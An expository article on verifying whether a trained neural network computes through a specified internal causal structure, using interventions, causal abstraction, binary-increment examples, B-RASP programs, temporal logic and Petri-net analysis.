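# Checking a Trained Network's Internal Causal Structure Against a Specification

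## What it means to check a network's internal causal structure

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations. Engineers choose the layout of these operations, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside them, called weights, until the network's outputs on example inputs are close to correct. Nobody writes the intermediate steps, so a network trained to add may use the method taught in school, another valid method, or a shortcut that fails on rare inputs. Its answers to ordinary sums may look the same in each case.

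Checking a network's internal causal structure means writing down a precise series of steps, called a specification, and testing whether the network produces its outputs through those steps. Most of this work falls under mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's parts produce its behaviour. Its basic definitions come from the theory of causation.

### Activations, causal models and interventions

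When a network runs, each part uses its weights to combine numbers from earlier parts and passes on the result, called an activation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) contains an example small enough to follow by hand. A network receives the input (0, 1), which stands for "false, true". It computes two intermediate activations, −0.34 and 0.94, and from them the output −1.2. An output above zero counts as "true", so the answer is "false". Suppose someone overwrites the first activation with 1.34 during the run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The output rises by 1.68, the same amount as the activation, to 0.48, and the answer changes to "true".

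Overwriting an activation in this way is an example of an intervention, a concept defined more generally for structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes. It can be drawn as a diagram with a box for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, or replaces its equation, and leaves every other equation unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls an intervention "hard" when it replaces the equation with a constant. This removes the arrows into the variable but keeps the arrows out of it.

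Setting the first activation to 1.34 is different from finding an input that produces that value. On such an input, the second activation would probably differ too, so we couldn't tell which of the two had changed the output.

### Two ways to carry a digit

Adding 1 to a number of three binary digits, or bits, turns 011 (three) into 100 (four), while 111 wraps round to 000. We label the input bits x₂, x₁ and x₀, from top to bottom, and the output bits y₂, y₁ and y₀. Adding 1 always flips the bottom bit. A higher bit flips only if a carry reaches it, so we need to compute two carries, c₁ into the middle bit and c₂ into the top bit. Then y₁ = x₁ XOR c₁ and y₂ = x₂ XOR c₂, where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1.

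In specification A, each carry is the AND of all the lower bits:

- c₁ = x₀
- c₂ = x₁ AND x₀

In specification B, each carry is the next lower bit AND the carry below it. The carry below the bottom bit is the added 1 itself, which leaves:

- c₁ = x₀
- c₂ = x₁ AND c₁

In any undisturbed run, c₁ equals x₀, so A and B give the same output on all eight inputs and testing outputs alone can't tell them apart. Setting c₁ to 0 during the run on 011 distinguishes them.

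| Run on input 011 | c₁ | c₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, undisturbed | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| B, undisturbed | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| A, with c₁ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 110 |
| B, with c₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 010 |

Under A the top output bit stays at 1, because c₂ looks past c₁ to the input bits. Under B it drops to 0, because c₂ depends on c₁. (The middle bit changes in both cases.)

An output requirement concerns only pairs of inputs and outputs, for instance that the output must be the 3-bit input plus one. An internal requirement concerns the steps in between, for instance that the carry into the top bit must depend on the carry into the middle one. A and B meet the same output requirement but differ in whether they meet an internal one. The same gap appears in trained networks. An undated article from the Stanford AI Lab cites experiments in which networks answered perfectly on the test data but departed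 from the intended causal model when the experimenters intervened on their activations.

A failed intervention test is stronger evidence against a specification than a passed test is for it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can match an algorithm under intervention without using the claimed variable when it runs normally.

### The exact model is already there, and too big to read

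No one has to discover a causal model of a trained network because, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) puts it, "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input supplies the conditions set from outside, the activations and outputs are the variables, and each layer's formula supplies the equations. Anyone who has the network's weights has these equations and can set any activation to any value, whereas an economist who draws a causal model of inflation has to guess at the equations and can seldom intervene. This doesn't mean that the network reasons about causes or contains a causal model of the world, and McGrath and colleagues are careful not to claim that it does.

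The difficulty is size, since the language model in that study has 7 billion parameters. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that in deep learning generally, people already have, in one sense, all the low-level causal facts, but these facts do not help them understand what the network is doing. The task is therefore to check a much shorter causal model, with a few variables that a person can name, against the network's exact one. If the short model and the network give matching results under corresponding interventions, the short model is a causal abstraction of the network.

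Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, construct an example by hand. Their network has thirteen variables, made up of four inputs, two layers of four activations, and an output. It decides whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The specification is a shorter model with seven variables. Four are the inputs, one records whether the first pair matches, one records whether the second pair matches, and the last compares the two records. An alignment map states which activations in the network correspond to which variables in the specification. Here, the variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to two activations in the first layer, and it is true exactly when those two are equal. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the specification.

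A second circuit from the same authors produces the same outputs but is wired differently. One intermediate variable computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Another still records whether the first pair matches, but nothing downstream uses it. Someone who only read the variables during normal runs would find one that records whether the first pair matches in both circuits. Changing that variable flips the answer in the original circuit but has no effect on the answer in the second.

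For a system of several interacting parts, a Petri net, in which transitions move tokens between places, may be a better short model than a set of equations.

### Samples, bounds and proofs

Suppose a network follows specification A, and someone checks it against specification B by setting c₁ and comparing the network's output with the one B gives. With eight inputs and two possible values of c₁, there are sixteen cases. In eight of them, the new value of c₁ equals the old one, so nothing changes. In the other eight, A and B disagree only in the four where the middle input bit is 1. The network therefore agrees with B in 12 of 16 cases, a score of 75%, even though it lacks the dependence of c₂ on c₁ that B specifies.

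How much a check establishes depends on how it covers such cases:

- **A test on samples** tries some of them and reports the score. Ten cases picked at random from the sixteen, with repeats allowed, would all agree with B about one time in eighteen.
- **A statistical bound** turns a sample score into a limit on the failure rate over everything the sample came from. If all ten picks agree, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of putting limits on a proportion, gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 26%. The true rate is 25%, so the bound is correct and still too loose to expose the fault.
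- **A proof over all cases in a stated set** leaves nothing to chance. Here it means running all sixteen.

The stated set deserves as much attention as the proof. A network would represent the carry as one or more decimal numbers, and sixteen successes with values that stand for 0 and 1 do not establish what happens halfway between them.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) apply statistical bounds to 46 small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) that they trained to add, subtract or do both. They tested each model on a million questions and describe it as 99.999% accurate if it gets fewer than ten wrong. For a model with nine errors, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval reaches up to about 17 errors per million, so the label slightly overstates the accuracy the test establishes. The larger worry is the mix of questions,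 because the longest chains of carries occur in only roughly 3 out of 10,000 ten-digit additions. A network that failed on every one of them would still score 99.97% on questions drawn at random.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues exhaustively check another hand-built network for comparing two pairs. Three shapes in four positions make 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Their code tests all of these, along with 81² = 6,561 interventions that give one intermediate variable the value it has on another input, and 81³ = 531,441 that do so for both intermediate variables. These swaps are called interchange interventions and are the main tool for checking trained networks. The network matches the specification in every case, which is conclusive, but only for these three shapes. No one can list every input to a network that accepts ordinary text, so a proof for such a network needs another method.

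Evidence about a network's outputs can differ in strength from evidence about its internal steps. Quirke and colleagues report statistical bounds on their models' answers, while they ran detailed causal tests of the carrying mechanism on four representative models.

### Why the inside matters

Checking a network's answers would be enough if it only had to answer a fixed list of questions, but Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that this is rare. People observe a small sample of what a system does and want to predict the rest, including what it will do after further training, and the task itself often has vague boundaries. They think an account of the network's internal steps can help with this, provided the network handles new inputs through the same steps.

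Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The team started from a known causal model of how the network solves the task and located its variables among the activations. They then predicted whether each new answer would be right by checking whether those variables still functioned as the causal model describes. When they changed the currency format, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, the network's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%, even though the format should not affect the answer.

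Each prediction method's score is the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier trained on activations at the end of the question, regardless of their causal role, scored 0.955 on the original questions and 0.627 on the altered ones. The causal method's score fell from 0.907 to 0.856, and it ranked first on eight of ten kinds of alteration.

This is good evidence, with two qualifications, that internal variables carry over to untested inputs better than surface signals do. First, the method reached 0.856 only with a rule for reading the answer out of the network's text. A cruder version, which scores only the first few words or word pieces, reached 0.624. Second, on ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the causal methods did no better than the network's own confidence, probably because the available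 causal model of that task is very incomplete.

Arithmetic is a cleaner case because the right answer is always known. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer that added five-digit numbers with few errors. They found that it computes the answer from left to right and uses only a couple of lower columns for each digit. From this they predicted that it would fail when a carry has to pass through several columns. Experiments confirmed that the network handles 45 + 55 but is unreliable on 445 + 555.

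Output tests aimed at long carries would also have found this fault, and such tests are worth running. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes some for networks that add two, three or four numbers and score above 97% on ordinary questions. When every column produced the largest possible carry, the networks were still generally accurate, but accuracy fell as the count of numbers grew. However, someone has to think of long carries before writing such a test, and in most tasks the hard cases are less obvious than in addition.

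Knowing a network's mechanism also helps people repair it. The single-layer adder gets 99% of questions right but answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. Quirke and colleagues gave it more practice on hard sums, which sped up training but did not reduce the error. Adding attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, did not help either while the network had only one layer. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each, and the team trained it on data with many long carries. Of the 46 models in the study, 29 got fewer than ten questions wrong in a million.

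The team then looked inside four of the accurate models to see whether the missing step was now there. Swapping in a different value for the one carry that decides a digit changed only that digit of the answer, while control swaps that kept the carry's value the same did not change it. These networks sort each column into "carries", "does not carry" and "undecided", the last when its two digits sum to 9, and settle the undecided columns as they work from left to right. A specification based on the way people are taught to add would therefore have given the right answers but misdescribed how the networks compute them.

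## Writing the specification of the internal steps

"This network adds 1 by working out the carries" is a claim about internal steps, but no experiment could refute it as it stands. A checkable specification has to fix seven things:

1. the variables, and the values each can take
2. an equation for each variable
3. which variables may influence which
4. the alignment map from variables to activations, or the class of maps that an experimenter may search
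5. the inputs that the claim covers
6. the interventions that it covers
7. the amount of disagreement that it tolerates

If the author leaves any of these open, a defender of the claim can explain away a failed test.

### How an omission protects a false claim

In the three-bit increment, a carry c₁ goes into the middle bit and a carry c₂ into the top bit. Suppose the author names the carries without saying that each is 0 or 1, and an experimenter then finds an activation with three distinct levels. The author can call the middle level "undecided" and count the finding as a success. Some trained adders do have an undecided state, but that is a reason to specify three values before the test rather than leave the number open.

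Without an equation for c₂, specifications A and B both remain possible, so the author can accept the output that either one predicts when an experimenter sets c₁ to 0.

Complete equations also determine which variables may directly influence which others. Geiger and colleagues count one variable as a direct cause of another if, for some fixed setting of all the other variables, changing the first changes the value that the equation gives for the second. But people often know the influences before they know the equations. They can then draw the influences as arrows, where a missing arrow means that one variable does not directly affect another. Suppose a specification says that the top output bit depends on c₂ but doesn't rule out other routes from the lower input bits. If an experimenter changes c₂ and the output stays the same, the person who wrote the specification can reply that the lower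 bits reached the output some other way.

In a medical example from *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a scientist's causal diagram has no arrow from gender to recovery from a heart condition. If recovery still varies with gender among patients of the same age and treatment, the diagram is wrong. Scientists read such predictions off a diagram using a rule called d-separation, which determines whether a set of variables blocks all influence between two others. Zhang and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that in models without randomness this rule is equivalent to a condition on how values spread through the equations. A missing arrow is therefore a testable claim about a deterministic network too.

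An unrestricted alignment map is at least as serious a gap. Any layer that retains the three input bits contains enough information to work out both carries, so someone free to apply any formula to that layer's activations could "find" a carry in a network that never computes one.

If a claim doesn't state which inputs it covers, its defender can dismiss counterexamples. For example, a network might fail on a 16-bit number with a 0 followed by fifteen 1s, where the carry has to pass through fifteen bits, and the defender could reply that the claim was only about ordinary numbers.

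The choice of interventions can change the score by a lot. The network that follows specification A scores 75% against B over all sixteen cases, but only 50% over the eight in which the intervention changes c₁. An author who doesn't say in advance which interventions count can pick the better score afterwards.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large networks as aiming, in practice, for approximate causal abstraction, which does not require an exact match. Without a stated limit on error, almost any score can count as "approximate".

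### From a Boolean program to a causal model

An author can write the equations from scratch or derive them from a program. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) starts from a program in B-RASP, a small language for computations that a transformer can perform. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) introduced B-RASP, in which every value is true or false, as a version of an earlier language, RASP.

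A B-RASP program takes a string of symbols, and each of its lines produces a row of 0s and 1s with one entry for each position in the string. The program begins with a row for each symbol, which has a 1 wherever that symbol occurs. Later lines build new rows from earlier ones, using two kinds of operation:

- A position-wise operation combines earlier values at the same position, using AND, OR and NOT.
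- An attention operation brings in information from another position. For each position i, it picks the leftmost or rightmost position j that meets a stated condition, and computes a value from the entries at i and j. If no position meets the condition, it uses a default.

A carry reaches a bit exactly when there is no 0 to its right. One attention operation can compute this for every bit at once. It searches the positions to the right for a 0 and outputs 0 if it finds one, or the default of 1 if it doesn't. On the input 010, the searches from the first two bits both find the final 0, so neither bit receives a carry.

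In Lu and colleagues' task, the network receives an n-bit number b₁…bₙ, with the highest bit first, then a # sign, and has to produce the next number, y₁…yₙ, one bit at a time. Their program has three operations for each output position k:

- Bprev(k) = bₖ (retrieve the input bit)
- Cin(k) = bₖ₊₁ AND … AND bₙ (compute the carry from all the lower bits)
- Yout(k) = Bprev(k) XOR Cin(k) (compute the output bit)

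The lowest bit has no bits below it. By convention, an AND of nothing is 1, so the lowest bit always flips.

Lu and colleagues compile the program into a structural causal model in four steps:

1. Make each program variable a variable of the model, with the values 0 and 1.
2. Treat the input symbols as conditions set from outside.
3. Copy each variable's equation from the program.
4. Draw an arrow to each variable from everything that its equation uses.

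Each line of a B-RASP program uses only earlier lines, so the arrows never form a loop. On the input 011, the model gives:

| Position k | Bprev(k) | Cin(k) | Yout(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 XOR 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 (AND of nothing) | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |

The output is 100, which is correct. This model has three variables at each position, or nine for a three-bit number, though Lu and colleagues call it a three-variable model. Its carries are the same as in specification A, because each depends directly on the input bits and not on other carries.

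The compiled model makes testable predictions. If an experimenter sets Bprev(2) to 0 during the run on 011, the model predicts an output of 110. The middle bit becomes 0 XOR 1 = 1, and the top bit stays at 1 because its carry depends on the input bits, not on the retrieved copies. A network that computed its carries from the retrieved copies would output 010.

The study also fixes the rest of the seven items:

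| Item | Choice in the increment study |
|---|---|
| Variables and values | Bprev, Cin and Yout at each position, each 0 or 1 |
| Equations | The three above |
| Permitted influences | Those in the equations |
| Alignment map | For each variable, one weighted sum of activations, at any of four places in a two-layer transformer |
| Inputs | Numbers of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 bits |
| Interventions | Swap in one variable's value at one position from another input, using only pairs of inputs where that value differs |
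| Tolerated error | Agreement above 95% for each variable, averaged over positions |

With a threshold of 90%, all fifteen combinations of variable and bit width would pass, but with 99% only one would. Averaging over positions can also hide a failure at one position. If a 16-bit network matched the model perfectly at fifteen positions and only half the time at the sixteenth, it would still pass with an average of about 97%. A stricter specification would set a threshold for each position separately.

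Lu and colleagues also predict where each variable should appear. They expect bit retrieval in an attention layer, and the carry and the output in the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. They place the carry in an MLP because they treat it as a pointwise operation. But under Yang and colleagues' definition, a position-wise operation can't combine bits from several positions, so an attention operation has to bring them together first. An MLP could then finish the calculation, but the prediction that the carry appears there comes from Lu and colleagues' own account of the circuit and doesn't follow from B-RASP.

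### What the expressiveness theorem leaves open

Lu and colleagues base their choice of language, B-RASP, on a theorem by Yang and colleagues. A program or transformer recognises a set of strings if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. The theorem shows that B-RASP programs and the kind of transformer Yang and colleagues study both recognise exactly the "star-free" sets. These are the sets that can be built from single symbols by joining strings end to end, merging sets and taking complements, without an operation for "repeat any number of times". For example, the set of strings made by repeating "ab" is star-free, but the set of even-length strings of a's is not.

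These transformers use hard attention, in which each position draws on exactly one other position. Transformers trained in practice use softmax attention, a weighted average over many positions. Yang and colleagues state that their results do not apply to softmax attention. Lu and colleagues trained softmax transformers and acknowledge that no formal guarantee covers them.

Even with hard attention, the theorem implies little about a fixed number of bits. The three-bit task has only eight correct strings, and every finite set of strings is star-free. Size is more informative. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved that for some sets of strings a small hard-attention transformer is enough, while the smallest recurrent network is exponentially larger. (A recurrent network takes its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state.)

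The main limit of both results is that they only concern which weights exist, and training might find weights that implement a different program for the same task. For example, Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a B-RASP program that checks increments without a carry variable. It uses a single attention operation to locate the previous number and check that one bit has risen from 0 to 1, every lower bit has fallen from 1 to 0, and every higher bit is unchanged. The theorem gives no reason to expect a trained network to follow Lu and colleagues' three steps rather than a program like this one.

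Training might also fail to find any solution. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Yang and colleagues cite researchers who constructed a softmax transformer that computes parity, and others who found that transformers failed to learn it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers a proof of why they fail. When inputs are long enough, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, since every flip changes the answer, and the paper concludes that transformers can't learn it at those lengths.

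The increment has no such inputs either, because flipping bₖ always flips yₖ. Yet Lu and colleagues trained transformers to compute it at up to 24 bits. If the proof applies to their setup, "long enough" must mean longer than 24 bits.

A network may learn a task by a shortcut. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites a case of a transformer that computed parity with an MLP that had memorised which counts are odd and which are even. So although a B-RASP program is a reasonable hypothesis about a trained network, the evidence for it has to come from tests on that network.

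### Choosing a language for the specification

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that any algorithm can be written as a causal model, so the choice of specification language mostly affects what an author can state directly and how long the specification will be.

A causal model suits a fixed flow of data, where the system computes each variable once and the arrows never change. Its definition includes interventions. It is less convenient for a repeating process, which needs either a copy of every variable for each step or a loop of arrows. Geiger and colleagues use a loop to model bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items. Any sorted list solves the model's equations, so the model describes the result of the process but not the order of the swaps.

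A transition system describes order better. It consists of a set of states and a list of which states can follow which. Temporal logic adds notation for claims about sequences of states. In linear temporal logic, the version that Yang and colleagues use, "p since q" is true now if q was true at some earlier moment and p has been true at every moment in between. A specification for an automated coding system could require that "no edits since approval" be true whenever the system releases a program.

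The same logic works for positions in a string, where the carry becomes "there is no 0 later". Yang and colleagues prove that linear temporal logic and B-RASP define exactly the same sets of strings. However, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that for some small transformers, every equivalent formula is exponentially larger.

A process calculus is a notation for building transition systems out of parts. Its terms describe one action following another, a choice between actions, or two processes running in parallel and synchronising on shared actions. It is useful when the claim is about how the parts communicate. An author can also generate a transition system from the terms and apply temporal logic to it.

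Petri nets are well suited to describing concurrency, conflict and shared resources. If two events need the same token, only one of them can happen, and if they need different tokens, they can happen in either order or together. A plain transition system that allows one event at a time can represent both orders, but it can't directly represent the events' independence.

Ordinary temporal logic has no operator for interventions. *Causality and Decision-making* (Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, 2025) adds one. It models a system as a set of components, each with a set of observable behaviours and a rule that gives its next behaviour. The rule can depend on the component's own current behaviour and on those of a stated set of other components. Exactly one component updates at each step. The logic has operators for "in every possible next state", "in some possible next state" and "after some intervention,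 this can hold at the next step". An intervention replaces the rules of chosen components, and the new rules stay in force. It can't add new influences between components.

In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, one component cycles through stages 1, 2 and 3, and a second switches on only if it updates while the first is at stage 2. They replace the first component's rule with "always go to stage 1" and conclude that the second stays off. This is true if the first component is at stage 1 or 3 when the rule changes. If it is at stage 2, the second may update before it does and switch on. Equations that don't represent time would miss this case.

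The logic's intervention operator means that *some* intervention has the stated effect, so refuting the claim requires ruling out every possible replacement rule. A checkable specification should therefore name the rule. The logic also has a "separating conjunction", which splits a system into two overlapping subsystems and makes a separate claim about each. The shared components must not depend on anything outside the overlap, so there is no useful way to split a system in which every component influences every other, directly or through a chain. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that causal chains in their systems correspond to causes under Halpern and Pearl's widely used definition. The work is theoretical, and its main application is to web services such as logins and databases, not neural networks.

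A causal model is the natural choice for a single forward pass, in which a network computes each activation once and in a fixed order.

A recurrent network applies the same update rule to its internal state at every symbol, so it is already a transition system. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that if the state consists of D numbers of k bits each, the network is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. Ten numbers of eight bits give 2⁸⁰ states, or about 10²⁴, so the specification has to group them into a few meaningful ones. If only a fixed number of steps matters, the specification can instead be a causal model with a copy of each variable for every step. The same choice arises when a language model generates text, because each new word or word piece is added to the input for the next pass.

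For a system of several learned parts, the choice of description depends on the claim. A Petri net can directly represent parts that run at the same time or compete for something, such as two agents that share one tool. Chakraborty and colleagues' logic fits better when the claim is about how the whole system would behave if someone replaced one part's rule, for example by retraining that part. Either description can treat each part as a single component, with a separate causal model for the steps inside it.

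## Modelling interacting components as a Petri net and checking the model

A Petri net consists of places and transitions. A place usually stands for a condition, such as "the carry is 1", and a token in the place means the condition holds. A transition stands for an event that changes some conditions. Arcs, drawn as arrows, run only from places to transitions or from transitions to places. The marking, which is the number of tokens in each place, is the complete state of the net.

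The state changes only when a transition fires. A transition can fire when each of its input places (those with an arc leading to it) holds at least one token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. *Petri Nets*, a tutorial by Murata (1989), also allows weighted arcs, which move several tokens at once, but they are unnecessary in nets for true-or-false conditions. If several transitions can fire, the net doesn't specify which one does, or when.

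### The exclusive-or step as a net

In Lu and colleagues' program for adding 1, the last step for each bit is an XOR of the retrieved input bit, B, and the carry, C. A Petri net for this step can give each variable one place for each value: B0 and B1, C0 and C1, and Y0 and Y1 for the output. Esparza models true-or-false program variables the same way in the lecture notes *Petri Nets* (2015).

Although using one place per variable, left empty to represent 0, would be more compact, an ordinary transition can't test whether a place is empty. Inhibitor arcs allow that test, but Esparza and Nielsen report in *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024) that no algorithm can decide in general whether a net with two or more inhibitor arcs can reach a given marking.

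Four transitions cover the four combinations of inputs:

| Transition | Removes a token from each of | Adds a token to |
|---|---|---|
| t₀₀ | B0, C0 | Y0 |
| t₀₁ | B0, C1 | Y1 |
| t₁₀ | B1, C0 | Y1 |
| t₁₁ | B1, C1 | Y0 |

On the input 011, the middle bit is 1 and a carry reaches it, so the net for that bit starts with one token in B1 and one in C1. Only t₁₁ can fire, because every other transition needs a token that isn't there. Firing t₁₁ removes both tokens and puts one in Y0. This is correct, since 011 plus one is 100, whose middle bit is 0.

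The incidence matrix records the effect of every transition on every place. Each entry is the number of tokens that the transition adds to the place minus the number that it removes:

| | t₀₀ | t₀₁ | t₁₀ | t₁₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Y0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Y1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The marking after any series of firings is the initial marking plus one column for each firing.

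Now add up the rows for B0, B1, Y0 and Y1. The sum is 0 in every column, so no firing can change the total number of tokens in these four places. The total starts at 1. Writing M(p) for the number of tokens in place p, every marking that the net can reach therefore satisfies

M(B0) + M(B1) + M(Y0) + M(Y1) = 1.

Such an equation is called an invariant. The same argument with the C rows gives M(C0) + M(C1) + M(Y0) + M(Y1) = 1. Together, the two invariants prove that no place ever holds two tokens and that the output is never both 0 and 1. The proof takes a few additions, regardless of how long the net runs.

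The invariants don't guarantee that the net keeps running. After t₁₁ fires, the only token is in Y0, and no transition removes it, so the net stops. That is fine for a single calculation, but a component that handles one input after another needs a reset, which removes the output token and adds tokens for the new values of B and C. The reset takes eight more transitions, one for each combination of the two possible outputs and four possible new inputs. Each removes one token from the Y places and adds one to the B places and one to the C places, so both invariants still hold.

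### When several components read the same value

The XOR net uses up its inputs, which is a problem when another component also needs them. In specification A for the three-bit increment, the bottom input bit x₀ is used to calculate the bottom output bit and both carries. If each calculation removes the token for x₀, the first to fire prevents the other two from ever firing.

One remedy is to add a transition that removes the x₀ token and puts a token in each of three new places, one for each calculation. Another is to use a read arc, which lets a transition check for a token without removing it. *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models* (Tarraf, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses both.

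Without read arcs, a transition can check for a token by removing it and immediately putting it back. *Complexity Results for 1-safe Nets* (Cheng, Esparza and Palsberg, 1995) uses this method to look up the variables of a logical formula. But two transitions can't read the same token at the same moment, because they compete for it. The entry in the incidence matrix is also −1 + 1 = 0, the same as if the transition were not connected to the place. For his matrix equations, Murata therefore assumes that no place is both an input and an output of the same transition.

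If t₁₁ only reads B1 and C1 through read arcs, it can fire repeatedly and keep adding tokens to Y0. A place called "pending" prevents this. It starts with one token, which each of the four XOR transitions must remove to fire. The resulting net produces one output and keeps its inputs.

### Reachability, deadlock and liveness

The reachability question is whether some series of firings leads from the initial marking to a given one. If the net has finitely many reachable markings, Esparza's notes give a simple way to find them all, which is to start with the initial marking, fire each transition that can fire, record every new marking, and repeat from each new marking until no more appear. The result is the reachability graph, which for the XOR net with its reset contains only six markings, one for each of the four inputs and one for each of the two outputs.

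A net is 1-safe if no reachable marking puts more than one token in any place. A token can then mean that a condition holds. The two invariants already prove that the XOR net is 1-safe, so the reachability graph isn't needed to check this.

A net is deadlock-free if, in every reachable marking, at least one transition can fire. Liveness is stronger because it requires that, from every reachable marking, *every* transition can still fire at some later point. If the reset always put in B0 and C0, the net would never deadlock, but t₁₁ could fire only on the first input, so the net would not be live. With all eight reset transitions, it is live.

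These checks can expose faults that are hard to see in any one component. Esparza gives the example of two agents that request information from each other and must each wait for an answer before continuing. In the first design, both agents can send a request at the same time and then wait forever. In the second, an agent that detects this answers the other's request and keeps waiting for its own answer. This removes the deadlock, but an uncooperative agent can now get all its questions answered without ever answering one. A third design is fair but can deadlock again. Someone who checked only for deadlock would have accepted the second design, so fairness has to be a separate requirement.

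### Finding which events cause or exclude each other

A reachability graph shows the possible orders of events, but it can be hard to tell from it which event made another possible. An unfolding shows this explicitly. It covers every possible run of the net, with a separate copy of a transition for each occasion on which it could fire and of a place for each token that could arrive there. The unfolding has no loops, and each transition in it is a single event.

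Any two events in an unfolding then have one of these relations:

- One **causes** the other if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The second event then needs a token that the first helped to produce.
- They **exclude** each other if they compete for a token, or if earlier events that they depend on do.
- Otherwise they are **independent**, and can happen in either order or at the same time. Murata's term for this is "concurrent".

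Specifications A and B give the same outputs, but their unfoldings differ. Suppose both nets use copies and start on the input 011. In A, the event that computes the upper carry, c₂, uses a copy of x₁ and a copy of x₀. No path leads from the event that computes the lower carry, c₁, to the c₂ event, so the two events are independent. In B, the c₂ event uses a copy of the c₁ token, so the c₁ event causes it. A log of one run might not show the difference, because c₁ could also be computed first in A.

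We can show exclusion by adding one transition that loads x₀ as 0 and another that loads it as 1, both of which consume the same "not yet loaded" token. The two loading events then exclude each other, and any event that depends on one excludes any event that depends on the other.

If a net can run forever, its unfolding is infinite, but for a 1-safe net a finite initial part of the unfolding represents every reachable marking. That part can be much smaller than the reachability graph. For example, ten independent events that each happen once give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 reachable markings but only ten events in the unfolding.

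### How hard the checks are

If places can hold any number of tokens, an algorithm can always decide reachability in principle, but the worst cases need too much time and memory to be practical. Lipton proved in 1976 that the problem needs at least exponential memory, and in 1981 Mayr gave the first complete proof that it is solvable. Czerwiński and Orlikowski settled its exact difficulty in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), proving that no algorithm can do essentially better than one that Leroux and Schmitz had analysed in 2019. (Vector addition systems are equivalent to Petri nets.) Leroux independently proved the same lower bound in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021).

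"Ackermann-complete" means that the computation needed in the worst case grows roughly like the Ackermann function. Czerwiński and Orlikowski define this function using a series of functions. The first doubles its input, and each later one applies the one before it n times, starting from 1. The second is therefore 2ⁿ, and the third is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function applies the nth function in the series to n. Its value is 16 at n = 3 and a tower of 65,536 twos at n = 4. Liveness is just as hard to decide, according to *Structural Liveness of Conservative Petri Nets* (2025).

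1-safe nets are far easier to analyse, because a net with n places has at most 2ⁿ markings. Cheng and colleagues proved that reachability, liveness and deadlock are PSPACE-complete for these nets. This means that an algorithm can solve each problem using memory polynomial in the size of the net, and that each is at least as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory.

Their method for reachability needs little memory because it stores only the current marking and a step counter, about two bits for each place. It guesses which transition to fire next and can stop after 2ⁿ steps for a net with n places, because any longer series of firings must have repeated a marking. A standard theorem turns this guessing into a systematic search that still needs only polynomial memory. The search may still take very long, since a net with 60 places could have more than 10¹⁸ markings.

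Deciding whether a given net is 1-safe is also PSPACE-complete. Cheng and colleagues point out that designers can often guarantee 1-safety by how they build the net, and the two invariants of the XOR net are a small example.

A net for a single forward pass, built with copies, has no loops. If it is also 1-safe, it always stops, so testing for deadlock is pointless. Reachability is still NP-complete for such nets. It is quick to check whether a proposed series of firings leads to the target marking, but finding one that does may take exponential time.

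### A sound net that computes the wrong function

Changing one arc in the XOR net, so that t₁₁ puts its token in Y1 instead of Y0, makes the net compute OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. With this step at every bit, 011 plus one would come out as 111.

All the checks of the net's structure give the same results as before. The net is 1-safe and satisfies the same two invariants. Without the reset it stops after one firing, and with the reset it is live and has six reachable markings. These properties concern how tokens flow through the net, and they hold even though the tokens go to the wrong place.

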